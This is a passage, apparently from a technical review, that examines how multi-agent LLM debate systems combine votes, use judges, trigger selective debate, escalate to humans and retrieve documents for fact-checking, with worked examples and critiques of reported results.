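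The gains to individual agents also did not improve the group's majority vote. On the disputed questions, average accuracy was 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read peers' reasons. Yet the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% accurate in both conditions. Reading reasons corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. An agent that switches to the right answer does not change the vote's result if it is still outvoted or if the majority was already right.

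To tell whether agents are correcting errors or conforming to their peers, a team needs an answer key for a sample of items, each agent's first answer, and its second answer both with and without access to its peers. Showing agents only their peers' labels separates the effect of the peers' reasons from the effect of how many peers chose each label. The team also has to compare the final votes.

Making agents more stubborn can prevent helpful switches as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues gave a prompt encouraging independence in the fifth of cases where an agent was most likely to follow its peers. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they used the answer key to give the prompt only to agents that were already right and at high risk of switching, accuracy in that group rose by 14.6 points. This targeting isn't possible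 on unlabelled items, because it requires knowing which agents are right.

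## How is the final label decided when agents disagree?

At the end of round 1, agents A, B and C on the Everest panel answered "supported" with confidence 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55, while D and E answered "refuted" with confidence 0.95 and 0.90. The final label depends on the rule used to combine these answers.

| Rule | Total for "supported" | Total for "refuted" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | supported |
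| Highest single confidence | 0.60 | 0.95 | refuted |
| Summed confidence | 1.70 | 1.85 | refuted |
| Summed log-odds | 0.81 | 5.14 | refuted |
| Summed log-odds, if D and E are really right 58% of the time | 0.81 | 0.65 | supported |

The log-odds rule gives an agent with confidence p the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With log-odds weighting, an agent at 0.5 is guessing and gets no weight, whereas summed confidence would count it as half a vote. B's confidence of 0.60 has a weight of 0.41 and D's 0.95 has a weight of 2.94, so D outweighs seven agents like B. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, and the agents are calibrated and err independently, no other way of combining these numbers is more accurate. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so D and E together give odds of 19 × 9 = 171 to 1 for "refuted", and the other three give 2.24 to 1 for "supported". Dividing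 171 by 2.24 gives odds of 76 to 1 that the claim is false, or a probability of 98.7%.

Suppose, however, that a team tests D and E on a few hundred human-labelled claims and finds that they are right only 58% of the time when they state a confidence of 0.9 or more. Each then deserves a weight of 0.32, and "supported" wins with a probability of 54%. The label flips once their true accuracy drops below 60%, and the team cannot tell from the five answers alone whether it has. Rules that give more weight to stated confidence do more damage when that confidence is misplaced, so a plain majority vote is safer if no one has measured the panel's calibration.

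The corrected weights give the wrong label here, because D and E are right about the equator. A formula that does well over many claims will still mislabel some, and it doesn't account for the content of the argument.

The log-odds rule also assumes that the agents judge independently. If E just repeats D, the panel contains one strong opinion instead of two, and the odds for "refuted" are about 8.5 to 1 rather than 76 to 1. Agents also aren't independent if they have all read the same misleading document, or if they have debated, since each one's final confidence already includes what it took from the others. The rule therefore suits round 1 answers better than later ones.

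### Confidence weights in practice

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) chooses the final answer with a vote weighted by each model's confidence. Three different models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) answer a question, state their confidence and discuss for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agree. Models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so *ReConcile* uses a fixed table to spread out the confidence scores before the vote.

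| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

For the Everest panel, this gives 0.3 for "supported" and 1.6 for "refuted". The table is the same for every model and task, so the result would be the same even if D and E were right only 58% of the time. The table corrects for general overconfidence, but not for differences in reliability between agents.

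On 100 questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time, a majority vote 77.1%, and the single most confident agent 74.7%. In a separate comparison on the same questions, weighting by raw confidence scored 78%, so using the table gave about one more correct answer per 100 questions. Chen and colleagues chose the table after trying alternatives on two of their benchmarks, so the results may slightly overstate its benefit.

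The mix of models mattered more than the weights. Using three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, while removing confidence from both the discussion and the vote lowered it by 1.3. Weights also matter less as a debate goes on, because every rule returns the same label when agents are unanimous, and the panels had agreed on every question by the third exchange.

Motger and colleagues also describe weighting agents by how consistently they answer across rounds. On the Everest claim, this would give more weight to D and E, which kept their answer, but also to B, which kept its answer despite their argument. A and C would get less weight because they changed their answers in response to that argument.

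### Consensus and vetoes

A panel can also withhold a label until enough agents agree. In round 1, three of the five Everest agents answered "supported", which satisfies a simple majority but not a two-thirds requirement. Under the two-thirds rule, the panel would continue to round 2 and reach "refuted" by four to one. Under a unanimity rule, the panel would still have no label, because any agent can block one and B won't change its answer.

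*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three consensus rules with four kinds of vote. Three Llama 3 agents with expert personas took turns in a debate. Under consensus, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended once enough of them agreed. Under voting, the agents debated for three rounds and then voted, continuing for another round if the vote was tied.

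With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus was 2.8 points better than voting on three sets of knowledge questions, but voting was 13.2 points better on three reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning tasks. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model, in the appendix, support this recommendation much less clearly.

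| Task | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answers from a passage) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (everyday reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
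| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The 26-point gap on murder mysteries disappears with the larger model. According to Kaesberg and colleagues, the small model had failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, so the gap had little to do with how the panel decided. The advantage of consensus on knowledge questions shrinks to 0.7 points. Only voting's lead on SQuAD persists. That task scores free text by word overlap with a reference answer, so it is a poor guide to labelling.

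Two of the consensus rules also seem to have been equivalent. One required more than 50% agreement and the other more than 66%, but two agents out of three satisfy both. Their scores on StrategyQA with the small model still differed by 3.5 points, which suggests how much results can vary by chance. Consensus panels stopped after 1.4 rounds on average and voting panels after 3.4, so differences between consensus and voting could partly reflect how long the agents talked.

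The results on unanswerable SQuAD questions are more relevant to classifiers, because many fact-checking schemes have a label for "not enough information". Consensus did better than voting on these questions, and unanimity did best. Approval voting, in which an agent may endorse any number of answers, worked badly. On MMLU, 59% of the small model's debates ended without a decision because agents approved nearly everything.

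In a further test, agents could object to the panel's final answer and replace it. They challenged 75% of the wrong answers the researchers planted. But when they challenged the panel's own answers, the replacements were no better overall, and on the reasoning tasks they made about 3% of answers worse.

A veto can also apply in only one direction. This is common in moderation, where missing a threat may be worse than flagging a joke. Suppose each of five independent agents catches 70% of real threats and wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts.

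| Votes needed to flag a post | Threats caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.001% |

If any one agent can flag a post, the system catches almost every threat but also flags two in five harmless posts. Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so changing the number of votes needed to flag a post would have a smaller effect on their results.

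### Letting a judge decide

Unlike a formula, a judge that reads the transcript can notice that D and E answered the question asked and the others did not. Motger and colleagues found that judges weigh the arguments in 13.4% of the debate designs they reviewed. Some systems use several judges. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, evaluate model outputs with advocates, a judge and an optional jury, and a system in Motger and colleagues' review has judges vote on the verdict.

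The disadvantage is that one model now decides every disputed item, so its errors carry over into the final labels. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, cite evidence that models favour text they wrote, a particular risk when the judge and debaters belong to the same model family. They also cite work in which weak judges produced inconsistent gains. A judge may also favour whichever side speaks first. It can accept a plausible but false argument, as the debaters did in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

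As safeguards, Chang and Chang take the judge from another model family, hide which agent wrote what, require quotations for each point, and average the scores of at least three judges. They also check whether the verdict changes when they reverse the order of the debaters or swap one judge for another. In a test on 100 items, swapping judges changed the winner in 2% to 3% of cases. Agreement between judges on a standard scale was 0.68, which Chang and Chang call tentatively acceptable. They use the judge's scores as weights instead of letting it choose the label. These checks show that a verdict is stable, but judges trained on similar data could still agree on a wrong one.

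*SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single judge with repeated evaluations. The system words the evaluation in several ways and combines the results, giving weight to evidence and accounting for how much the results vary. This guards against a verdict that depends on the wording of one prompt, but it doesn't remove a bias that appears with every wording.

### Debating only the uncertain items

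A controller can prevent most disagreements from starting. Baba and Chudziak (2026) report the most detailed test on a labelling task in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, which extends their earlier system for student essays. The new task is to decide whether one statement supports another from the same paragraph, attacks it, or has no direct relation to it.

1. A manager agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates a probability for each label. If the highest one exceeds a threshold, that label is final and no debate takes place.
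2. Otherwise, a proponent and an opponent argue for the two most probable labels, as in the earlier system. A debater assigned "none" must argue that no link exists.
3. A judge running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the transcript and chooses the label. Its instructions tell it to penalise leaps that the text doesn't support and to answer "none" if neither side has grounds for a link.

The test set had 2,407 pairs. In the table, weighted F1 differs from macro F1 in giving common labels more weight.

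| Procedure | Pairs debated | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | F1 for "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0 | 0.562 | 0.656 | 0.383 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the judge's definitions, no debate | 0 | 0.578 | 0.666 | 0.412 |
| Debate below 0.70 | 332 (14%) | 0.585 | 0.672 | 0.427 |
| Debate below 0.75 | 1,160 (48%) | 0.571 | 0.680 | 0.374 |
| Debate every pair | 2,407 (100%) | 0.561 | 0.664 | 0.378 |

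Debating every pair was no better than accepting the manager's first guess. It corrected 249 labels and introduced 236 errors. It also scored lower than the judge's model did when given the same definitions but no debate transcript, so reading the debate seems to have made a capable model slightly worse. On the 332 pairs below the 0.70 threshold, debate corrected 84 labels and introduced 48 errors. A split that uneven would be unlikely if debate were equally likely to correct a label or introduce an error.

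The evidence that selective debate beats a good single agent is much weaker. The lead is 0.007 in macro F1, and Baba and Chudziak did not test it for significance. Most of the lead comes from the "attack" label, which has only 42 test pairs, so one or two pairs could account for the difference on that label. They also appear to have chosen 0.70 because it scored highest on the test pairs, which favours selective debate over baselines that had nothing to tune.

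Those 42 cases also account for the fall in macro F1 when the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Weighted F1 increases over the same step, from 0.672 to 0.680. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent told to reason step by step had the highest weighted F1 of any method without training, 0.684. The manager's estimates are so close together that this small change in threshold more than triples the number of debates, so the threshold would be hard to reuse on other essays.

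The selective version improves on the manager by sending uncertain pairs both to a debate and to a stronger model. Sending the same 332 pairs straight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no debaters, would show which change helped. This missing comparison would be more useful than any of these refinements.

Other systems use signs of uncertainty besides the top probability. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (2026) starts a debate on a paragraph if the two best labels have nearly equal scores, if a rule-based guess differs from a model's, or if the candidate labels overlap. Three different 8-billion-parameter models then exchange one round of rebuttals. The program accepts only labels that were candidates before the debate. This stops the agents from adding new labels, but it also excludes the correct label if the search missed it.

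### Safe to debate, but not always useful

The usual argument for selective debate is that agents should debate where they disagree. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested this in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They drew three independent answers to each of 300 questions that require combining several facts, then compared the majority answer with the result of a two-agent debate. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

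| Three first answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate corrected | Debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Debate improved accuracy overall only when all three answers differed. Of the 47 questions that debate corrected, 31 were ones where at least two answers matched, but it spoiled a similar number of such questions. (The paper's abstract describes these 31 as unanimous wrong votes, but only 17 of them were.) No rule based on disagreement can separate the questions debate corrects from the ones it spoils, since they look identical before the debate.

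The counts also suggest why debate is safe in the last row. When the agents disagreed, the vote was nearly always wrong, so debate had few correct answers to change. Debate was not much better at fixing errors on these questions, since it corrected about a quarter of the vote's wrong answers in every row (17 of 61, 14 of 56 and 16 of 62). This is consistent with the threshold between corrections and corruptions, because the controller chose items with low initial accuracy.

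Debating only the questions with three different answers scored 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for debating every question and 40.3% for voting. Always picking the better of the vote and the debate for each question would have scored 56.0%. For Ministral 3 8B, the same rule of debating only three-way splits scored 50.7%, and voting scored 49.0%. Neither improvement over the best fixed method is statistically significant.

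Hu and colleagues then tried to find the hidden errors by asking Llama for one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong and whether to change that answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 correct ones, so the method could not separate wrong answers from correct ones. Llama may have changed its answers because they were challenged, or because the prompt made "change" the natural way to finish the reply.

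*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) also uses self-criticism but doesn't rely on the model's decision alone. One agent gives an answer with its reasoning, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from this text, including hedging words, words of contrast, readability and the type of question. A small neural network then uses these features and the stated confidence to decide whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others.

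In one study, debate on medical exam questions corrected 11.9% of answers, turned 6.6% from right to wrong, and did not change whether the other 81.5% were correct. It used six times as many tokens as a single agent. Debating every question raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9%. A perfect rule for choosing which questions to debate would have reached 88.5%, by keeping the corrections and avoiding the new errors. On school mathematics, debate corrected 19.1% of answers and turned 14.0% from right to wrong.

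Fan and colleagues report that iMAD used up to 92% fewer tokens than other methods and was up to 13.5% more accurate, but these are the best results from many comparisons. The network's training procedure penalises overconfidence and is meant to single out errors that a debate could fix, but the training labels record only whether the agent's first answer was right. Given Hu and colleagues' results, a good predictor of wrong answers could still save many tokens and avoid much of the damage debate does, while missing a large share of the useful debates.

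SELENE changes how the verdict is reached and also triggers debate selectively, based on differences in meaning between answers and on any mismatch between the confidence a model states and the probability it assigns to its own words. Verma and colleagues report that the whole system used nearly 50% fewer tokens and improved accuracy and calibration on two public question sets and an internal one. These results combine the effects of both changes, so they don't show how much selective debate contributes on its own.

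### Controlling a debate and ending it

The controller can also change how a debate runs once it has begun. Chang and Chang's system, MACI, has two settings, which they call dials. One sets a minimum quality for evidence and arguments, and the program discards anything below it. The other sets how aggressively two agents are instructed to challenge each other. It starts at about 0.9, where the agents attack, and falls towards 0.5 or lower, where they build on points of agreement.

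Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer instead of a single label. A moderator program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, how much the cited evidence overlaps, and how good the evidence and arguments are. When more rounds stop reducing the disagreement or uncertainty, the moderator makes the debate less combative and raises the standard for evidence. The debate ends when progress has stalled for several rounds and the evidence is good enough. In one dengue fever case, the disagreement score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then 0.02 over three rounds.

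On 1,500 diagnoses from lists of symptoms, results were as follows.

| Method | Correct first diagnosis | Calibration error | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1% | 0.126 | 6,800 |
| Majority of 20 answers | 73.9% | 0.139 | 92,300 |
| Debate with fixed aggression | 74.1% | 0.103 | 22,600 |
| MACI | 77.8% | 0.081 | 18,400 |

Here a debate beat a vote that used five times as many tokens. Removing the evidence filter lowered performance by 5.2 points, keeping the agents combative throughout lowered it by 3.9, and keeping them cooperative throughout lowered it by 6.0. The filter therefore seems to matter about as much as the tone. Its evidence score measures how similar in meaning the cited passages are to a model of the target, so it tests relevance, and a false passage on the right subject could still pass.

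Unlike in most labelling tasks, the models could name any of more than 100 diseases in their own words, which splits a vote among many answers. When Chang and Chang restricted the answers to a list of 30, accuracy was already 95% to 97%. They say that a majority vote usually suffices for five or fewer labels, and most moderation and fact-checking schemes have about that many.

MACI's second test looks closer to ordinary labelling, but its results are hard to interpret. Two agents with opposing partisan starting points rated the political slant of 619 news articles from −2 to +2. MACI's ratings were on average 0.12 away from zero, compared with 0.51 for the average of Democratic and Republican raters. Chang and Chang treat the smaller number as less bias. However, it measures only distance from the centre, regardless of the article's content, so a program that rated every article 0 would get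 a perfect score.

### When to ask a person

Some disagreements should end without a label from the panel. How sure it must be before acting depends on what mistakes cost, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) models the choice. If a human check costs c and a wrong label costs w, then acting on a label that is right with probability p costs (1 − p)w on average. Asking a person, who is assumed to be right, costs c. It is cheaper to ask when

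p < 1 − c/w.

If a check costs $1 and an error costs $10, the panel should act on its own only when its confidence is above 0.9. Like log-odds weights, the formula fails if the stated confidence is inaccurate. An agent that states 0.95 but is right 58% of the time would pass the test, and acting on its labels would cost an average of $4.20 per item, compared with $1 for checking each one.

Several methods use items that people have already labelled to set the threshold for accepting an answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) turns the agents' final answers into one probability per label and keeps every label that reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the panel gives "refuted" 0.75, "supported" 0.15 and "not enough information" 0.10. Only "refuted" reaches the threshold, so the system returns it. If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, two labels reach it,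 and a person receives them as a shortlist. If no label reaches the threshold, the person reviews the item from scratch. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, applies a similar test after every round. Its method looks up similar past debates, calculates a cautious lower estimate of how often those panels were right, and stops the debate only if the estimate is high enough.

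The number of labelled items needed depends on how much certainty the team wants. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) passes a judge's unsure verdicts to a stronger judge and sets the threshold using items that both have labelled. With about 100 such items, the cautious estimate of accuracy is several points below the measured one, so a careful team can approve only thresholds that lose almost no accuracy compared with the stronger judge. The items should also be separate from those used to report results. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which sends a small model's uncertain grading decisions to a larger one, however, chose its threshold on the evaluation data. Unlike Baba and Chudziak's study, it checked by cross-validation that this made little difference, and it states that real use would need a held-out set.

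*CascadeDebate* (Chang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) puts debates and people into one chain. A small model answers first. If it is unsure, several agents at that level discuss the item before the system calls a larger model, and the process repeats at the next level. Only items that remain unresolved go to people. The system beat chains of single models and stand-alone debates by up to 26.75% on five question sets. Adjusting the confidence thresholds during use raised accuracy by 21% to 52% relative to fixed ones. An accuracy of 50% with fixed thresholds, for example, would rise to about 60% to 76%, so the choice of threshold could matter as much as the debates.

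An item can go to a person before it has passed through every model in the chain. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025), a small model can decline an item outright instead of passing it to larger models that would probably decline it too. On average, this raised the share of unanswered items by 4.1% but cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

Passing an item to a stronger model helps only if that model knows something the first one doesn't. *JEV-as-a-Judge* has the second judge work without seeing the first verdict so that it won't repeat the first judge's mistake, but even independent judges can share an error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) found this problem on PopQA, a set of factual questions that models must answer from memory. Both the small and the large model lacked the facts, so the researchers gave up testing signals for when to escalate.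 Such items need a person who knows the answer or a document that contains it.

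## Does retrieving documents help debating agents to check claims?

A short encyclopedia entry on Chimborazo would have given agents A, B and C the fact they overlooked when they labelled the Everest claim. Claim-checking systems supply such documents in three ways, which differ in when the search happens and who reads the results.

The simplest way to retrieve documents for a debate is to search once beforehand and give every agent the same passages. MADKE, the system in *Learning to Break* (2023), builds one pool of passages from Wikipedia and Google. The agents pick from this pool in each round but can't add to it. If the first search returned only pages about tall mountains, no agent will read about the equatorial bulge later, even if the agents need that information to settle the debate.

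Agents can also search again after each round. When D brings up the bulge, A can look for the summit farthest from Earth's centre and find Chimborazo. Alternatively, each agent can have its own source, such as an encyclopedia for one and the live web for another. Discussion can then add information that a vote lacks, because the agents have different facts to report.

Agents can also debate whether to keep searching. In *TRIO* (2026), a proponent argues that the passages found so far are enough, and an opponent either proposes a new query or concedes. A moderator then names the winner. The agents argue only about the evidence, and their exchanges serve as training data for a retrieval system.

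### How Tool-MAD checks a claim

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated searches with separate sources. Its two debaters run on the same model, but one searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other uses a web search service. The possible labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info".

1. Each agent writes a query from the claim alone.
2. Its tool returns three documents.
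3. The agent explains what the documents show about the claim and gives a label.
4. A model scores each answer for faithfulness to the documents and relevance to the claim.
5. If the two labels match and all the scores are high enough, the debate ends with that label.
6. Otherwise, each agent reads the other's answer and either keeps its query or writes a new one. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, for at most three rounds in all.
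7. If the third round ends without an accepted agreement, a judge reads the debate and each agent's average scores, then chooses the label.

In symbols, let x be the claim, i an agent and j its opponent. From round 2 on,

qᵢ(t) = Query(x, gⱼ(t−1), qᵢ(t−1))

Dᵢ(t) = Retrieveᵢ(qᵢ(t))

gᵢ(t) = Respond(x, Dᵢ(t), gⱼ(t−1)),

where q is the query, D the documents and g the answer. The last line contains only the current round's documents, so an agent that finds the right page in round 1 can lose it by changing its query.

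Changing the search query can also correct the result of a debate. One claim concerned how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in over his career. The first queries returned figures for single seasons, and the system answered "not enough info". A new query for the career total returned 1,860, which led the system to the correct label.

To calculate the faithfulness score F, a model splits the answer into m statements and gives each a value v of 1 if the documents support it and 0 if they don't:

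F = (v₁ + … + vₘ) / m.

Suppose an agent labels the Everest claim "refuted" and makes four statements: Earth bulges at the equator, Chimborazo is in Ecuador, Everest is higher above sea level, and Chimborazo's summit is farther from Earth's centre. If its documents support only the first three, F is 0.75. Tool-MAD requires 0.7, so the answer passes even though the label depends on the unsupported statement.

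Faithfulness measures only how closely an answer keeps to its documents, which may be irrelevant or false. For example, an agent that answers "supported" because Everest is the highest mountain and K2 is the second highest can score a perfect 1, since any list of mountains supports both statements.

The relevance score is meant to catch irrelevant answers. A model writes several questions that the answer could fit, and a program averages their similarity in meaning to the original claim. For the K2 answer, the model might write "Which mountain is the highest?", which could still score well because its subject is so close to the claim's.

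Jeong and colleagues set the relevance threshold at 0.8 after finding that most answers scored above it. They describe applying both the relevance and faithfulness thresholds to each round's scores, but their published algorithm applies them to a running total. If the program follows the algorithm, an agent that scores 0.4 for faithfulness in each of two rounds would pass in round 2 with a total of 0.8.

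A language model produces the faithfulness score, so the score can contain the same kinds of error as the answers. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system that ties claims to word-for-word quotations from the sources. A separate model built for this kind of judgment then checks whether the claims follow from the quotations. People can check the quotations too. The system marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for ordinary debate, but a higher rate doesn't by itself mean better labels.

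### How much the documents added

Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 claims sampled from each of four fact-checking datasets. FEVER and FEVEROUS contain claims based on Wikipedia, while FAVIQ and AVeriTeC draw on real-world questions and claims. The table gives the average accuracy over the four datasets.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, plain prompt | 47.0% | 58.4% |
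| One agent with a retrieval tool | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| Debate without documents | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| MADKE | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD scored 18.1 points higher than debate without documents. MADKE, with a single search, scored 15.1 points higher, so most of Tool-MAD's improvement came from having evidence at all. The share due to evidence is approximate because the debate without documents also differed from MADKE in format, using Liang and colleagues' adversarial setup.

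Retrieving documents helped much more on some sets of claims than on others. MADKE beat debate without documents by 29.5 points on FEVEROUS and 22.5 on AVeriTeC, but by only 1 point on FEVER. GPT-4o-mini may have learned many of the facts behind the FEVER claims during training.

With Llama, MADKE scored slightly below the plain prompt overall. It was 12 points better on FEVEROUS and 7.5 better on FAVIQ, but 7 points worse on FEVER and 20 worse on AVeriTeC. MADKE's accuracy on AVeriTeC was 58.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 31.0% with Llama. Since the method was the same, a gap that large suggests Llama had trouble using the passages or following the format.

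Tool-MAD's lead over MADKE is well established for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD's 95% confidence intervals extend about six points either way, and MADKE's scores fall inside them or at the edge on all four sets. The average lead is 3 points, or 24 of 800 claims. Its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the two scores came from separate samples, although a paired test on the same claims could be more sensitive. The intervals also leave out variation between repeated debates, which Jeong and colleagues considered too expensive to measure.

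Some of the recorded errors are debatable. For a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, the web agent found that the chief had recently died, which implied the label "refutes". The answer key predated the death and still listed "supports". Live search can therefore lower a system's score by finding newer information.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the methods on two medical question sets. On MedQA, which has multiple-choice exam questions, Tool-MAD scored 77.0%, MADKE 74.0% and debate without documents 58.0%. On PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe, all three scored below 30%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the PubMedQA results are weak evidence about whether retrieval helps.

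### Separate sources or repeated searches?

To find out which part of Tool-MAD mattered, Jeong and colleagues changed the two agents' tools. These are the averages over the four fact-checking sets.

| Tools of the two agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None and none | 51.8% |
| Web and none | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia and none | 61.1% |
| Web and web | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia and web | 71.0% |

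Two agents with different tools scored nearly 8 points higher than the better pair with the same tools. The pairs with the same tools could search again in every round, but they scored about 5 points below MADKE, which searched only once. The original MADKE combines two sources. If Jeong and colleagues' version did too, the variety of sources mattered more than the timing of the search.

Their test of query rewriting is consistent with this. When agents searched with the original claim in every round, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS and 1.0 on AVeriTeC, and didn't change on FAVIQ. Together, these losses amount to 11 of 800 claims. Removing the faithfulness and relevance checks lowered accuracy on all four sets, most of all on FAVIQ, where it fell by 4.5 points.

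On FEVER, accuracy was lowest after one round of debate, rose until the third and dipped slightly in the fourth. Jeong and colleagues used this result to set the limit of three rounds, which may slightly inflate Tool-MAD's FEVER score.

Tool-MAD did not test a single agent with both tools and the same budget as the debate. Its one single agent with retrieval had only one tool and did worse than a plain prompt, so it was a weak baseline. An agent that read Wikipedia and web results side by side would also have varied evidence, without any debate. The same budget would let it make many attempts, since a full Tool-MAD debate needs 24 model calls before the judge if each query, answer and score takes one call.

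*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well, which is that messages between agents can't contain more information about the label than the material they are based on. In Tool-MAD, however, an opponent's answer can prompt a search that adds new material. A single agent can also write follow-up queries, and only an experiment could show which approach finds better documents.

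### The same documents, with and without debate

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, kept the documents fixed and changed how the agents used them. They tested the agents on 500 AVeriTeC claims, each labelled as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. One agent defends the claim and another attacks it, both using the same documents. A moderator decides after each round whether to continue and gives the final label.

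The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o, though the debaters ran on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows accuracy with the documents that human fact-checkers relied on.

| Method | No documents | Retrieved documents | Fact-checkers' documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.4% | 52.2% | 64.2% |
| Vote among three | 47.6% | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| Cooperation between two | 40.6% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
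| Debate | 41.6% | 57.4% | 75.8% |

Better documents improved accuracy far more than debate did. Retrieved documents raised the debate's accuracy by 15.8 points, and the fact-checkers' documents raised it by another 18.4. Without documents, debate scored 6 points lower than the vote. With retrieved documents, it scored only 3.0 points higher than the vote and 0.4 higher than cooperation, so assigning opposing sides seems to have added almost nothing.

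Debate can still help agents interpret the evidence they have. One claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical support for babies born alive after an abortion. The documents mentioned a rejected amendment that would have added this duty, and both the single agent and the vote took the rejection as support for the claim. The opposing debater pointed out that the Act already contained the duty, so legislators had rejected the amendment as redundant. The moderator correctly chose "refuted". He et al. picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

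The debates also produced too many indecisive labels. With Llama 3.1 8B as moderator, they gave the label "conflicting evidence" to 26.2% of claims that belonged under another label, compared with 12.6% for a single Llama agent. He et al. suggest that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. The debate format may also contribute, because it produces a case for both sides of every claim.

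Training the moderator largely removed this problem and raised its accuracy with retrieved documents from 53.4% to 72.0%. A single Llama agent trained on AVeriTeC scored 70.2%, but the moderator had an extra stage of training, in which it learned to prefer corrected verdicts to its own mistakes. With only the first stage of training, the debate scored 67.2%, 3 points below the single agent, although that stage used only 2,148 of the 3,068 training claims. The fully trained moderator also got 65.0% of claims right with no documents, so much of what it learned did not depend on reading evidence.

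He and colleagues report that the untrained GPT-4o debate cost $0.021 per claim, the vote $0.028 and one agent $0.006, though their token counts and prices imply about $0.013 for the debate. The debate cost less than the vote because the debaters ran on a cheaper model, not because it used fewer tokens.

### New searches in a simulated courtroom

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system that treats a claim about COVID-19 as a court case. A model splits the claim into premises, and the program searches a collection of medical abstracts for each one. In every round, the plaintiff and the defence each name a gap in the evidence and propose a query, which a presiding model refines. Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues tested what happens when the agents can no longer search during the debate.

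A new document enters the shared pool only if its novelty is at least 0.20, where

novelty = 1 − (its highest similarity to any document in the pool).

A document with a similarity of 0.85 to one already there has a novelty of 0.15, so the program leaves it out. After the debate, the two sides swap roles and argue the case again. Three judges running on different models then vote.

| System | Accuracy on 120 claims | Average pieces of evidence |
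|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 71.7% | 5 to 12 |
| PROClaim without new searches | 74.2% | 37.5 |
| One call to DeepSeek-V3.2, with retrieval | 80.0% | 18.5 |
| PROClaim | 81.7% | 67.5 |
| One call to GPT-5-mini, with retrieval | 85.8% | 19.3 |

The first row shows a range because the paper gives two different counts. Standard debate had the least evidence of any system, which may explain part of PROClaim's 10-point lead over it.

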